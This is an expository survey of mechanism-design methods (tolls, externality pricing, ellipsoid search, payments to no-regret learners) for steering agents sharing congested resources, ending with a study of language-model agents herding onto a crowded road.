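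If the toll on $e$ rises by a tiny amount, the $n_e$ users of $e$ each pay that much more, while the last term falls by $c_e$ times that amount. The slope of $g$ is therefore $n_e - c_e$, so the capacity rule moves the toll in the direction that increases $g$. The operator can't calculate $g$ because it depends on every private value and delay weight, but it can measure the slope by counting the agents on $e$.

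The same derivation works for a large population when delays rise with load, if the potential replaces the agents' total cost. The rule then finds tolls that keep the loads within the limits, but the result is efficient only if the operator chose the right limits. For the agents whose private values for A range from 0.1 to 10 cents, a limit of 50 leads the rule to raise the toll to about 10 cents, and social cost is about 373 cents instead of the minimum of 330.

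### Tolls learned from traffic counts

*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applies the capacity rule to roads. Each road has a capacity and a fixed travel time. Drivers make different trips and value their time differently, and each can stay at home at some loss. The operator knows the capacities but sees only the number of cars on each road. Many cities already collect these counts with sensors in the road surface (Stanford HAI, *Counting Cars*, 2023).

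They call tolls market-clearing if no road is over capacity and every road with spare capacity has no toll. They prove that such tolls minimise social cost, even when delay weights differ. In any other arrangement that respects the capacities, the drivers' total cost in time and tolls would be at least as high and the operator would collect no more in tolls, so the time cost alone must be at least as high. This is an advantage over the marginal-cost toll, which the operator can't calculate from load when delay weights are unknown.

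Drivers' trips and values of time vary randomly from day to day, so no single set of tolls is right every day. The comparison is therefore with an operator who knows all the drivers' preferences each day and can change the tolls accordingly. The regret is the extra social cost over $T$ days. With $E$ roads, $U$ drivers, a largest capacity of $c_{\max}$, a largest cost of staying at home of $\lambda_{\max}$ and a step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the two guarantees are

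$$\text{regret} \le \frac{E\,(U+c_{\max})^2}{2}\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{excess load} \le E\,(\lambda_{\max}+c_{\max}+U)\sqrt{T}.$$

Both are needed, because an operator could achieve very low regret by letting everyone use the fastest road.

With 100 agents, one tolled endpoint with room for 50, and an alternative that costs no agent more than 30 cents, the bounds guarantee that after 10,000 rounds (a week at one job a minute), regret averages at most 1.1 cents per agent per round and excess averages at most 1.8 agents. Jalota and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Even if demand matches capacity on average, total demand over $T$ rounds can exceed capacity by chance, by an amount that grows at this rate.

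The excess load is a running total, so rounds when an endpoint is empty can offset rounds when it is overloaded. Suppose endpoint A takes 5 seconds and has room for 50 agents, while B takes 10 seconds and has room for everyone. Sixty hurried agents would pay up to 15 cents for a place on A, and 40 patient ones would pay up to 5 cents. With a step of 0.06, the toll climbs past 15 cents and all the hurried agents leave together. After that, A repeatedly has 60 users for five rounds and none in the sixth. The average is 50, so the running total doesn't grow, even though A is overloaded five-sixths of the time. If the agents' delay weights were more varied, they would leave a few at a time and the swings would be smaller.

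The only test was a simulation on the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with half the usual demand. The simulated drivers valued their time at about $5 to $100 an hour, in line with local incomes. Over long runs, the capacity rule had lower regret and less excess load than fixed tolls calculated from each group's average value of time. It also beat a cruder rule that moved each toll up or down by 10 cents, however large the excess was. But the cruder rule came close, with load only 8% over capacity, which is useful for an operator who can change prices only in fixed amounts.

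The simulated roads had fixed travel times, as in the theory. Extending the guarantees to delays that rise with load remains future work. When travel times are fixed, a driver's best route depends only on the tolls, so drivers don't need time to react to one another, as they do with the other methods.

### Averaging the externality

The capacity rule needs a limit for each endpoint. The method of Maheshwari and colleagues finds efficient loads without one. After each round, the operator measures the externality at the current load and moves the toll part of the way towards it:

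$$\tau_e \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\tau_e + \beta\,n_e\,d_e'(n_e).$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $d_e'(n_e)$ is the slope of the delay function, which is the extra delay that one more user causes each of the others. The operator needs the slope only at the current load, so it doesn't have to know the whole delay function. On A, the slope is always 0.1 seconds per user.

The next table compares the two rules for the agents with private values from 0.1 to 10 cents, treated as a continuous population. These agents settle at a load of $100-5\tau$. The capacity rule has a limit of 50 and a step of 0.05, and the externality rule has a weight of 0.5.

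| Price changes so far | Capacity rule: toll and load | Externality rule: toll and load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| 1 | 2.50 and 87.5 | 5.00 and 75 |
| 2 | 4.38 and 78.1 | 6.25 and 68.8 |
| 3 | 5.78 and 71.1 | 6.56 and 67.2 |
| Long run | 10 and 50 | 6.67 and 66.7 |

Only the externality rule reaches the efficient load. Averaging matters because, with a weight of 1 and no private values, the toll on A would alternate between 0 and 10 cents and the load between 100 and 0.

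If the tolls stop changing, they equal the externalities at the settled loads. Each agent then pays for the delay it causes others, as in Sandholm's scheme, so the loads are efficient if social cost curves upwards. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the process can stop at exactly one set of tolls. If there were two, both would produce the same efficient loads, and those loads have only one set of externalities.

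Maheshwari and colleagues' proof that tolls in routing games converge to efficient levels applies only when the tolls and the agents' choices start close enough to the efficient ones, the steps are small enough, and every route that is cheapest under the final tolls carries some traffic. They prove convergence from any starting point for another class of games, in which costs are quadratic and players affect one another symmetrically.

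Prices also have to change more slowly than agents learn. In *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical reason for this and a practical one, which is that frequent changes can make a system unstable and discourage people from taking part. In the mathematics, the agents' steps might shrink as $k^{-0.6}$ and the operator's as $k^{-0.9}$, where $k$ is the round. By round 1,000, agents would move 1.6% of the way towards their new choices each round, and tolls would move 0.2% of the way towards the externality. The operator can set the size of its own steps but not the agents'.

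### Why following the slope of social cost can fail

Changing the tolls slightly and continuing in whichever direction lowers social cost can fail, though it may seem more direct. Maheshwari and colleagues show this with just two links, each with a delay equal to its share of the traffic. Endpoints A and C, which both have a delay of load/10 seconds, form the same game on a different scale.

If A's toll is 12 cents and C's is zero, all 100 agents use C and wait 10 seconds, since even an empty A would cost 12 cents. If the operator lowers A's toll to 11.9 cents, nobody moves and total delay stays at 1,000 seconds. The slope of total delay with respect to the toll is zero, so the operator stops adjusting it, although an even split would halve the delay. The same happens whenever the tolls are more than 10 cents apart.

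The externality rule moves the agents out of this position. Nobody is on A, so its externality is zero, while the externality on C is 10 cents. With a weight of 0.1, the first update changes the tolls to 10.8 cents on A and 1 cent on C. The tolls are then close enough for one agent to move to A, and the next updates raise the number there to 11 and then 19. Eventually both tolls reach 5 cents and the agents split evenly.

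Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming that social cost is a convex function of the tolls, which rules out such flat stretches away from the minimum. This assumption fails in the example, even though the game is very simple. In 2016 Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed searching over loads instead of tolls. Social cost is often convex in the loads even when it isn't in the tolls. The operator picks target loads, adjusts the tolls until the agents come close to them, then uses the results to choose better targets. To adjust the tolls, the operator can use a method like the capacity rule, raising tolls where there is excess load.

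### Learning from every trial

The capacity and externality rules discard each observation after using it to change a toll. An operator that keeps its observations can rule out many possible delay functions with each trial.

In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014), Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues study an operator that knows the network, the demand and the loads it wants, but not the delays. In each trial, the operator sets tolls and observes the loads at which the agents settle, without having to measure any delays.

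The method keeps a region of possible delay functions and tolls, and tests a guess from the middle of that region. Suppose the operator wants 50 agents on A, knows that B takes 10 seconds, and believes that A's delay has the form $an+b$.

1. It guesses $a=0.2$ and $b=0$. Fifty agents on A would then wait 10 seconds, as on B, so no toll should be necessary. It charges nothing, and all 100 agents choose A. They wouldn't do that if A were slower than B, so $100a+b$ can't exceed 10. The guess gives 20, so the operator discards it, along with every other guess that breaks this limit.
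2. It guesses $a=0.08$ and $b=0$, which implies a toll of 6 cents. Now only 40 agents use A. The others prefer to stay on B, so $40a+b+6$ must be at least 10. The guess gives 9.2, so the operator discards it too.
3. It guesses $a=0.05$ and $b=2.5$, which fits both trials and implies a toll of 5 cents. Exactly 50 agents use A.

The last guess is wrong, since the true values are 0.1 and 0, but the toll is right. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that loads alone can't always identify the delay functions, and that the operator doesn't need them to. (Their proof requires all delays to rise at least slightly with load, so B should be read as an endpoint that hardly slows down.)

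For networks, the operator can choose guesses with the standard ellipsoid method, which surrounds the remaining possibilities with an ellipsoid, tests its centre, and uses each failed guess to cut away about half. If delays are linear, the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the final tolls produce the target loads exactly. If delays are convex polynomials of a known maximum degree, the tolls bring every load as close to its target as the operator likes, even if the agents are only approximately in equilibrium at each trial. The operator can also keep some links toll-free or cap the total toll that any user pays.

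When delays are linear, the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of links in networks built by joining links end to end or side by side. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, even for parallel endpoints. Twenty endpoints therefore need roughly twice as many trials as ten.

An operator that controls some of the jobs can also steer the others without tolls. In the two-endpoint example, it could place 50 of the 100 jobs on B itself, and the other 50 agents would choose A. In networks of the same simple kind, finding the right placement, if one exists, takes at most one trial per link. Finding it is harder in general networks, where learning how the agents would respond to every possible placement can take exponentially many trials.

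Finding prices by trial brings the agents to a target pattern of loads, but the operator still has to choose that target. Choosing well requires some knowledge of delays, unless the target is set by something else, such as a contract or a limit on power consumption.

### Learning the best tax

In *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025), the operator observes delays as well as loads and uses them to find the efficient pattern. It learns the marginal-cost toll as a function of load, one piece at a time. Its only assumptions about the shape of the delay functions are that delays and the marginal-cost toll never fall as load rises, and that the functions' slopes don't change too quickly.

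The operator compares two nearby equilibria to estimate the slope, which is how much each additional agent adds to the wait. If 60 agents on A wait 6 seconds, and a slightly higher toll leaves 59 agents who wait 5.9 seconds, the slope is 0.1 seconds per agent. The marginal-cost toll at a load of 60 is then 60 × 0.1 = 6 cents. The operator records this toll and interpolates linearly between the loads for which it has estimates.

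When the operator changes a toll to get the second equilibrium, the loads may jump too far for an accurate comparison. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues make every toll rise at least slightly with load, which ensures that the equilibrium loads are unique and change smoothly. The loads may also not change at all, as when A's toll was 12 cents in the earlier example. In that case, the operator calculates how far it can change the tolls before some agents would want to switch, then changes them by slightly more than that.

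It stops when every endpoint's load lies between neighbouring values it has already learned, or when no toll within the range it still considers possible would move the agents. The number of rounds needed for a social cost within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{m^2 L}{\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is the number of endpoints and $L$ limits how quickly the slopes can change. The number of possible routes or bundles doesn't appear in the formula, even though it can be exponential in $m$.

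The guarantee can still be very loose. In the two-endpoint example, with loads and delays scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $L=1$, getting within 1% of the lowest social cost could take up to 6,400 rounds, each with up to two sets of tolls. In practice the operator would learn the toll only near loads that occur. Cui and colleagues suspect that no method can improve on the general rate, but haven't proved it.

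Their model also assumes that all agents put the same value on a second of waiting. Measuring delays doesn't reveal delay weights.

### Changing prices before agents settle

Except where delays are fixed, all these guarantees assume that agents respond to one set of prices before the next arrives, or at least learn much faster than prices change. Maheshwari and colleagues note that their method can't succeed if agents would keep changing their actions even at constant prices.

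The toll can overshoot if the operator changes it faster than agents respond. Suppose the operator again uses the capacity rule with a limit of 50 and a step of 0.05, and agents have no private values, but the load on A now moves only a tenth of the way towards its settling level each round. If the operator still changes the toll every round, it keeps raising the price while agents are slowly leaving. The toll peaks at 12.5 cents, which is far too high, and A's load falls to 27, about half its limit, before the loads eventually reach 50. If the operator instead holds each toll for 20 rounds, agents complete 88% of each adjustment, and the toll rises to 5 cents without overshooting.

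Waiting doesn't help if agents never settle. At a toll of 5 cents, agents who use multiplicative weights with a step size of 1.1 would alternate between 10 and 90 on A, which would make the total delay 910 seconds in every round instead of 750. If the operator used average loads, both the capacity rule and the externality rule would leave the toll unchanged, because the average is still 50.

The methods also differ in how well they recover from a reading taken before the agents have settled. Under the capacity and externality rules, the operator keeps only the current toll, so later observations can correct an error. Under the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, the operator's deductions are permanent. Suppose that in the first trial above, with no toll, the agents had started at an even split and the operator had looked when only 60 had reached A. It would have concluded that the other 40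 preferred B, and therefore that A's delay at a load of 60 was at least 10 seconds. The true delay is 6 seconds, so the operator would have discarded the correct delay function. Bhaskar and colleagues allow for small departures from equilibrium, but this one is large.

Cui and colleagues' method is less vulnerable because it measures delays directly. If 60 agents on A wait 6 seconds, the operator learns A's delay at that load, whether or not the agents intend to stay. Cui and colleagues remark that their method can learn from such observations and might even find the best tax without seeing an equilibrium, though they don't prove this. The operator of a real server would also need to let the queue clear after each change in load, to avoid attributing an old backlog to the current users.

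If the agents need 20 minutes to settle after each change in tolls, 6,400 rounds with two sets of tolls each would take almost six months. The delays and the agents' objectives would also have to stay the same throughout.

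## Paying individual agents to learn what they want

An operator that can tell agents apart could pay each one a different amount for the same choice, instead of charging everyone the same toll. In the example of 100 agents with private values for A between 0.1 and 10 cents, the best arrangement puts the 33 who value A least on B. Each of them could save 3.2 seconds by moving to A, worth 3.2 cents, and would also gain its private value. If the operator pays everyone on B the same amount, it has to pay enough to keep the agent with the highest private value of the 33, which is 3.3 cents. That takes 6.5 cents each, or about 215 cents a round. Paying each agent only what it needs reduces the total to about 162 cents.

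To do this, the operator has to know every agent's private value. Of two papers by overlapping teams, *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* assumes the operator already knows what the agents want, and *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* shows how the operator can find out.

### Promises that cost little to keep

In the steering paper, Zhang and colleagues study an operator that knows each agent's utility, which is cost with the sign reversed. The operator doesn't know the agents' learning rules, only that they are no-regret learners and how fast their total regret can grow. It wants them to play a chosen equilibrium in nearly every round while its average payment shrinks towards zero.

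If the target weren't an equilibrium, the operator could never stop paying. To hold the even split in the two-endpoint example, the operator would have to pay 50 agents 4.9 cents each in every round. Payments that shrink to zero can only move agents from one equilibrium to a better one.

The marginal-cost toll couldn't do this for the ten agents on the batch-processing servers, which get faster as more agents use them. The agents would each wait only 1 second if they all used Q, but they stayed on P, where they each waited 2 seconds, because an agent that moved alone would wait 10. Suppose the operator promises every agent that uses Q a small bonus, plus 10 cents in any round when someone else is still on P. An agent that moves alone then has a net cost of zero or less, compared with 2 cents on P. If all the others are already on Q, its cost is at most 1 cent on Q, compared with 11 cents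 on P. So Q is the better choice whatever the others do. Once everyone has moved, the operator pays only the small bonus.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had already shown that an operator can support any pure equilibrium with promises of this kind. In some games the promise alone leaves an agent indifferent, so Zhang and colleagues add the bonus to break ties. Its size involves a trade-off. Scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and call the bonus $\alpha$. Every round in which an agent strays from the target adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret, so a larger bonus means fewer stray rounds but a bigger bill. For $n$ agents whose regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$, the choice

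$$\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4n\,R(T)}{T},$$

keeps both the average payment to each agent and the distance from the target below $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

The guarantee is very loose. With ten agents and $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$, it takes about 256 million rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to tighten the constants, and their simulated learners did much better than the bound. In most of their benchmark games, a small fixed cap on payments was enough to bring the learners to the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

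However, the operator can't fix its total budget in advance. If it did, learners could take the money whenever the operator made the bad equilibrium unattractive, then return to that equilibrium once the budget ran out. Their average regret would still vanish, because only finitely many rounds would be paid.

Jobs with several steps are harder to steer because the operator may see only the steps an agent took, not what it would have done at steps it never reached. Zhang and colleagues construct games in which the operator must reward a choice that seldom comes up, so the reward must be large. No fixed cap on payments per round is high enough for all such games. Steering works if the cap can grow with the number of rounds $T$, but the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

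Payments may also fail if the target requires agents to randomise. Suppose the operator wants two agents on separate endpoints each round, with a coin toss deciding who goes where. The operator has to tell each agent privately which endpoint to use. Following the recommendation is then a definite choice, which the operator can support with the same promises as before.

### Why a simple search goes wrong

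In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the operator knows the agents' utilities. Each round, the operator announces what it will pay each agent for each of that agent's options, then watches what the agents choose.

Suppose an agent gains 3 cents more from A than from B, delay included, and always takes the better option at the current payments. An operator who knows the difference is between 0 and 10 cents can find it by repeatedly halving that range. The operator first offers 5 cents for choosing B. The agent takes B, so the difference is less than 5 cents. The operator then offers 2.5 cents and the agent takes A, so the next offer is 3.75 cents. Ten offers narrow the range to about a hundredth of a cent.

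Suppose the agent chooses by running totals, as learners that use multiplicative weights roughly do. The operator pays 10 cents for B for 100 rounds, and B builds up a lead of 700 cents over A. The operator then cuts the payment to 1 cent. A is now better by 2 cents a round, but the agent stays on B for another 350 rounds, until B's lead is gone. An operator that inferred the agent's preference from these choices would wrongly conclude that 1 cent was enough. The agent has no regret during these rounds, since B is still the best single option over its whole history.

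### Cutting the payment for whatever the agent picks

Zhang and colleagues work around the agent's memory by treating the exchange as a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximize its total gain, including payments, while the operator tries to minimize it. The operator's payments for the options must add up to a fixed total, so the operator can't pay nothing.

Suppose the two payments in the example add up to 20 cents. The agent will exploit whichever endpoint gives it more, so the operator does best by making the agent's gain the same at both. The payments are then 8.5 cents for A and 11.5 cents for B, and the agent gains 11.5 cents either way. The two payments differ by 3 cents, which is the agent's preference for A.

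The operator can find these payments without knowing the preference. After each round it updates its list of payments $p$ by

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\,(p - \eta\,e_a),$$

where $a$ is the option the agent chose, $e_a$ is a list with a 1 for that option and 0 for the others, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest list that has the required total and stays within the allowed range. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $m$ options, payments lie between 0 and 2 and add up to $m$. The step size is $\sqrt{m/T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds. The average payment for each option approaches 1 minus its utility, measured relative to the average option. The operator therefore takes the negative of its average payments as its estimate of the agent's utilities.

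For a run of 3,600 rounds with 10 cents as the unit, both payments start at 10 cents, and each choice moves about 0.12 cents from the payment for the chosen endpoint to the payment for the other. An agent without memory would choose A for 13 rounds and then alternate, and the difference between the payments would stay near 3 cents. An agent with memory keeps choosing A for longer, so the payments overshoot and swing back, but their averages still give the right answer.

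To see why, suppose the rules of both sides guarantee a total regret of at most $15\sqrt{T}$ cents.

1. Had the operator paid 8.5 and 11.5 cents throughout, the agent would have gained 11.5 cents a round whatever it did. The operator did almost as well as this, so the agent gained at most $11.5T + 15\sqrt{T}$ cents.
2. The agent did almost as well as it would have on the better endpoint, so neither endpoint would have given it more than $11.5T + 30\sqrt{T}$ cents.
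3. If the average payments were $8.5+z$ for A and $11.5-z$ for B, one of the endpoints would have given it $11.5+|z|$ cents a round. Therefore $|z|$ is at most $30/\sqrt{T}$.

After 3,600 rounds, each average payment is within half a cent of the correct value, and the estimated preference for A is between 2 and 4 cents. Estimating that preference to within a tenth of a cent takes 360,000 rounds.

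The payments average about 10 cents a round, so the 3,600 rounds cost around 360 dollars. Zhang and colleagues allow only payments, but if every job has to go to one of the endpoints, an operator that can also charge could subtract 10 cents from both payments and recover most of this.

### Studying one agent at a time

With several agents, how much one gains from choosing A depends on what the others choose. The operator therefore studies each agent under every combination of the others' choices. It fixes those choices by paying each of the other agents 20 cents to choose its assigned option, which outweighs any preference of up to 10 cents. It then runs the procedure above on the agent under study.

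By the time the operator gets to the last agent, that agent may have been paid to sit still for thousands of rounds. It may have done so much better than it would have with any single option that it could choose badly for thousands more rounds and still have no regret, so its choices would reveal nothing about what it wants.

The operator avoids this by sending every agent a signal each round, either naming the option the operator is paying it to take or indicating that it is under study. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's regret stays low for each signal separately, which the agent can achieve by running a separate copy of its learning rule for each one. Whatever the agent gained while being paid to take a named option then doesn't affect how it behaves under study.

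Holding the other agents' actions fixed while learning about one agent is expensive. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that by default takes an option that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant. The operator can learn about the others only while it pays this agent to do something else, so its total payment grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds it needs to learn about them.

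### What no payment can reveal

Payments reveal only how much more an agent values one option than another, so the operator learns each agent's utilities except for terms that the agent's own action doesn't affect. Two games that differ only in such terms are strategically equivalent.

These terms can still determine which outcome is best. Each of the ten agents on P and Q might also lose 2 cents for every other agent on Q, perhaps because Q's traffic slows a network link that they all need. An agent can't avoid this loss by choosing differently, so it would respond to every offer as before. But if everyone were on Q, each agent would have a cost of 19 cents, compared with 2 if everyone were on P. An operator that relied on what it had learned from payments would move them all to Q, the worse server.

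The steering result for hidden utilities avoids the problem by giving the operator its own objective, which is a known function of the agents' choices. Total delay could serve as that objective if the operator knows the delay functions, but it would leave out any harm other than delay.

### Steering after learning

Once the operator has its estimates, it can calculate the best combination of recommendations and payments that gives agents no reason to disobey the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues call this a correlated equilibrium with payments. Unlike in the earlier paper, the payments can continue indefinitely if the result is worth the money.

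In the original two-endpoint example, suppose the operator minds a cent of payment as much as a second of delay.

| Agents on A | Total delay (s) | Payments to agents on B (cents) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 245 | 995 |
| 75 | 812.5 | 60 | 872.5 |
| 99 | 990.1 | 0 | 990.1 |

The even split is slightly worse than no intervention. The operator does best with 75 agents on A, and it can vary its recommendations so that the same 25 don't always wait. A toll would have produced the even split and raised some revenue.

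Zhang and colleagues prove that an operator that starts without knowing the utilities can come within an amount proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ of the best attainable value, averaged over all $T$ rounds, including those spent learning. Even an operator that knew everything from the start couldn't do better in the long run against agents that satisfy a somewhat stricter no-regret condition.

### Fifty agents

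These guarantees hide a factor that grows very quickly with the number of agents. Let $M$ be the number of joint action profiles, the ways in which all the agents together can choose. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to learn every utility to within $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to

$$\frac{n\,m^3 M^3 + n^4 m^4 M^2 C^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $m$ the largest number of options any of them has, and $C\sqrt{T}$ the limit on each agent's regret. With two agents and two endpoints, $M$ is 4. With 50 agents it is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and $M^3$ is about $10^{45}$.

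A better algorithm wouldn't help much, because the operator has too many preferences to learn. Each of the 50 agents has a separate preference between A and B for each of the $2^{49}$ ways the others can choose, which makes about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ unknown numbers. In each round the operator sees 50 choices between two options, or 50 bits. It would need about $2 \times 10^{15}$ rounds to learn every preference to within half a cent on a 10-cent scale, which would take more than 60 million years at one round a second.

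Congestion games have far fewer unknowns, since an agent cares only about how many others are on each endpoint.

| What the operator can assume about 50 agents and two endpoints | Unknown numbers per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2^{49}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Costs depend only on load | 50 | 2,500 |
| It also knows the delays, and each agent has one delay weight and fixed private values | 2 | 100 |

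In the last case, the operator could work out an agent's delay weight and private value from two measurements. Suppose the agent needs 13 cents to choose B when it would otherwise wait 2 seconds on A, and 9 cents when it would wait 4. Two extra seconds on A lower the payment it needs by 4 cents, so its delay weight is 2 cents per second. When the wait on A is 4 seconds, staying there saves the agent six seconds, which are worth 12 cents to it. It accepts 9 cents to choose B, so it must have a private value of 3 cents for B. If each measurement took 3,600 rounds, the operator would need 360,000 rounds for all 50 agents, or about four days at one round a second.

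This is a count of unknowns, not a theorem. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* gives no bound for congestion games, and its huge lower bound doesn't apply to them because the proof relies on games in which an agent's utility in one joint profile can be unrelated to its utility in another. A proof of a better bound would have to show that errors stay small when some agents change actions they are supposed to keep fixed.

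Another lower bound does carry over. An agent whose regret may be as high as $C\sqrt{T}$ can act as if its utilities were up to $C/(2\sqrt{T})$ higher or lower than they are, and the operator can't detect the difference. Learning the utilities to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, however simple the game. With $C$ at 15 cents and an error of half a cent, this lower bound is only 225 rounds.

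One could also model agents as a continuous population instead of as individuals. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies steering in this setting, using mean-field games.

### When only the learning rule is hidden

No-regret learners may use their whole history. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider this unrealistic for agents with limited cognitive resources and cite evidence that people rely too heavily on recent experience. Their agents are Markovian, meaning that an agent's next strategy depends only on its current strategy and the current rewards. The current strategy can still reflect earlier rewards. The paper's main learning rule, natural policy gradient, works like multiplicative weights in a one-step game, so an agent that has had a long run of payments for B will still choose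 B with high probability.

The operator also starts with different knowledge. It knows the game and the agents' rewards but not their learning rule, which is one of a finite list of candidates. It can simulate every candidate as often as it likes, but it gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them if it makes a mistake. Success depends on the agents' strategies at the end of the run and how much the operator has paid by then. Since only the final strategies count, the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium.

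Huang and colleagues tested this on a "stag hunt", in which two agents get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. In one experiment, the agents' learning rates varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the operator didn't know which. Huang and colleagues compared payment strategies designed for each average with one that updated its estimate of the average during the run.

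| Payment strategy | Slow learners (0.7): success rate | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners (1.0): success rate | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

An operator that wrongly assumes that agents learn quickly pays them too little and usually fails, while wrongly assuming that they learn slowly leads it to succeed but overpay by almost half. Updating its estimate of their learning speed avoids most of the overpayment, but the operator then sometimes fails with slow learners.

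The strategies in the table require the operator to see the agents' exact probabilities, which isn't possible with real endpoints. In another experiment, the agents were neural networks that moved around a small grid, and the operator saw only their recent behaviour. The agents learned to hunt the stag together when the operator paid them, but settled for hares otherwise.

The largest experiment had ten agents with two options each, and the operator benefited only if all ten chose the same one. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Some agents were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when the operator paid them more, which could prolong the payments. Small payments didn't reveal the types, because an avaricious agent behaved normally until its payments passed a threshold. Choosing payments to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly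 in 30 steps, whereas varying payments randomly took more than 300. After the 30 steps, the operator steered the agents about as well as one that had known their types from the start.

### Agents that mislead the operator

Avaricious agents only slow down, but an agent could also misrepresent what it wants, and individual payments give it a reason to. In the example at the start of this section, the agent on B with a private value of 0.1 cents gets 3.3 cents a round. If it could pass as the agent with a private value of 3.3 cents, it would get 6.5 cents.

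The no-regret assumption seems to prevent this. With $C$ at 15 cents, an agent can shift its apparent utilities by only about an eighth of a cent over 3,600 rounds without exceeding its regret limit. But satisfying the assumption may not be in the agent's interest. Suppose an agent that prefers A by 3 cents acts as if it preferred A by 6. The operator's payments settle at 7 cents for A and 13 for B, and the agent uses each half the time. It gains 10 cents a round on A and 13 on B, for an average of 11.5, the same as an honest agent.

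The agent's calculated regret is 1.5 cents a round, since it could have earned 13 cents a round by always using B. Over 3,600 rounds that is 5,400 cents, six times the limit. But this calculation holds the payments fixed, and the operator would have cut the payment for B if the agent had really used B every time. The lie therefore costs the agent almost nothing during the learning phase, and afterwards the operator offers it 6 cents to use B when 3 would have been enough.

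Agents with low regret can also cooperate. Zhang and colleagues allow them to choose their actions through a common program, as long as each agent's regret stays low.

An operator can remove much of each agent's motive to lie by basing its payment only on what the operator has learned about the other agents, because the agent then can't raise its payment through its own behaviour. But the operator can no longer tailor each payment to the agent receiving it, so it loses most of the saving from paying agents individually.

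## How language-model agents behave when they share a resource

The tolls and payments described so far work only if agents respond to their own costs. An agent may be slow or forgetful, but it must eventually leave an endpoint when another would serve it better. Language-model agents don't always do this. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 agents crowded onto one road for 100 rounds, although any agent on it could have switched roads and cut its trip by more than two-thirds.

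### Fifty agents on two roads

The two roads are identical, and a road that carries $n$ of the $N$ agents takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes. Everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all use one road. In each round, every agent is a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched off. The prompt contains the rules and the agent's own road and travel time on the last five days, followed by a traffic broadcast. It also includes an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

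Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, each in ten runs of 60 rounds. The first contained no information, and the second reported the previous day's travel times on both roads. The third was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth gave the same tip but warned that the road might become congested because many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch.

| Broadcast | Agents taking the previously emptier road | Agents changing roads each round | Average trip (minutes) |
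|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Previous travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| Tip | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 7% | 95 |

Without a report, too many agents switched to the faster road, as best-response theory predicts when everyone reconsiders at once. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every day. When agents received only the tip, about half followed it, and the average trip was only a few minutes longer than the 60.8 minutes expected if each agent chose a road by tossing a coin.

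Trips were as long with the warning as without any report, but for a different reason. About 96% of the agents used the same road day after day, and none of the ten groups had broken this pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

### Why the crowded road is not an equilibrium

When 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If one of the 47 switched alone, it would be the fourth agent on the other road, and its trip would take 26.4 minutes. This split is not a Nash equilibrium, because any agent on the crowded road could shorten its trip by switching alone.

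Rosenthal's potential measures how far the agents are from equilibrium. It is 2,040 at the even split and 2,814 at 47:3, not far below its maximum of 3,040, when all the agents are on one road. If one agent moved to the emptier road, the potential would fall by 68.8, the number of minutes that agent would save, and 22 such moves would lead to the even split. In theory, improving moves must come to an end, but the theory doesn't cover agents that decline an improving move when offered one.

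These agents aren't no-regret learners either. If the others' choices had stayed the same, an agent on the crowded road would have saved about 69 minutes a day by always taking the other road, and this regret didn't shrink over 100 rounds. So Zhang and colleagues' guarantees for steering with payments don't cover these agents.

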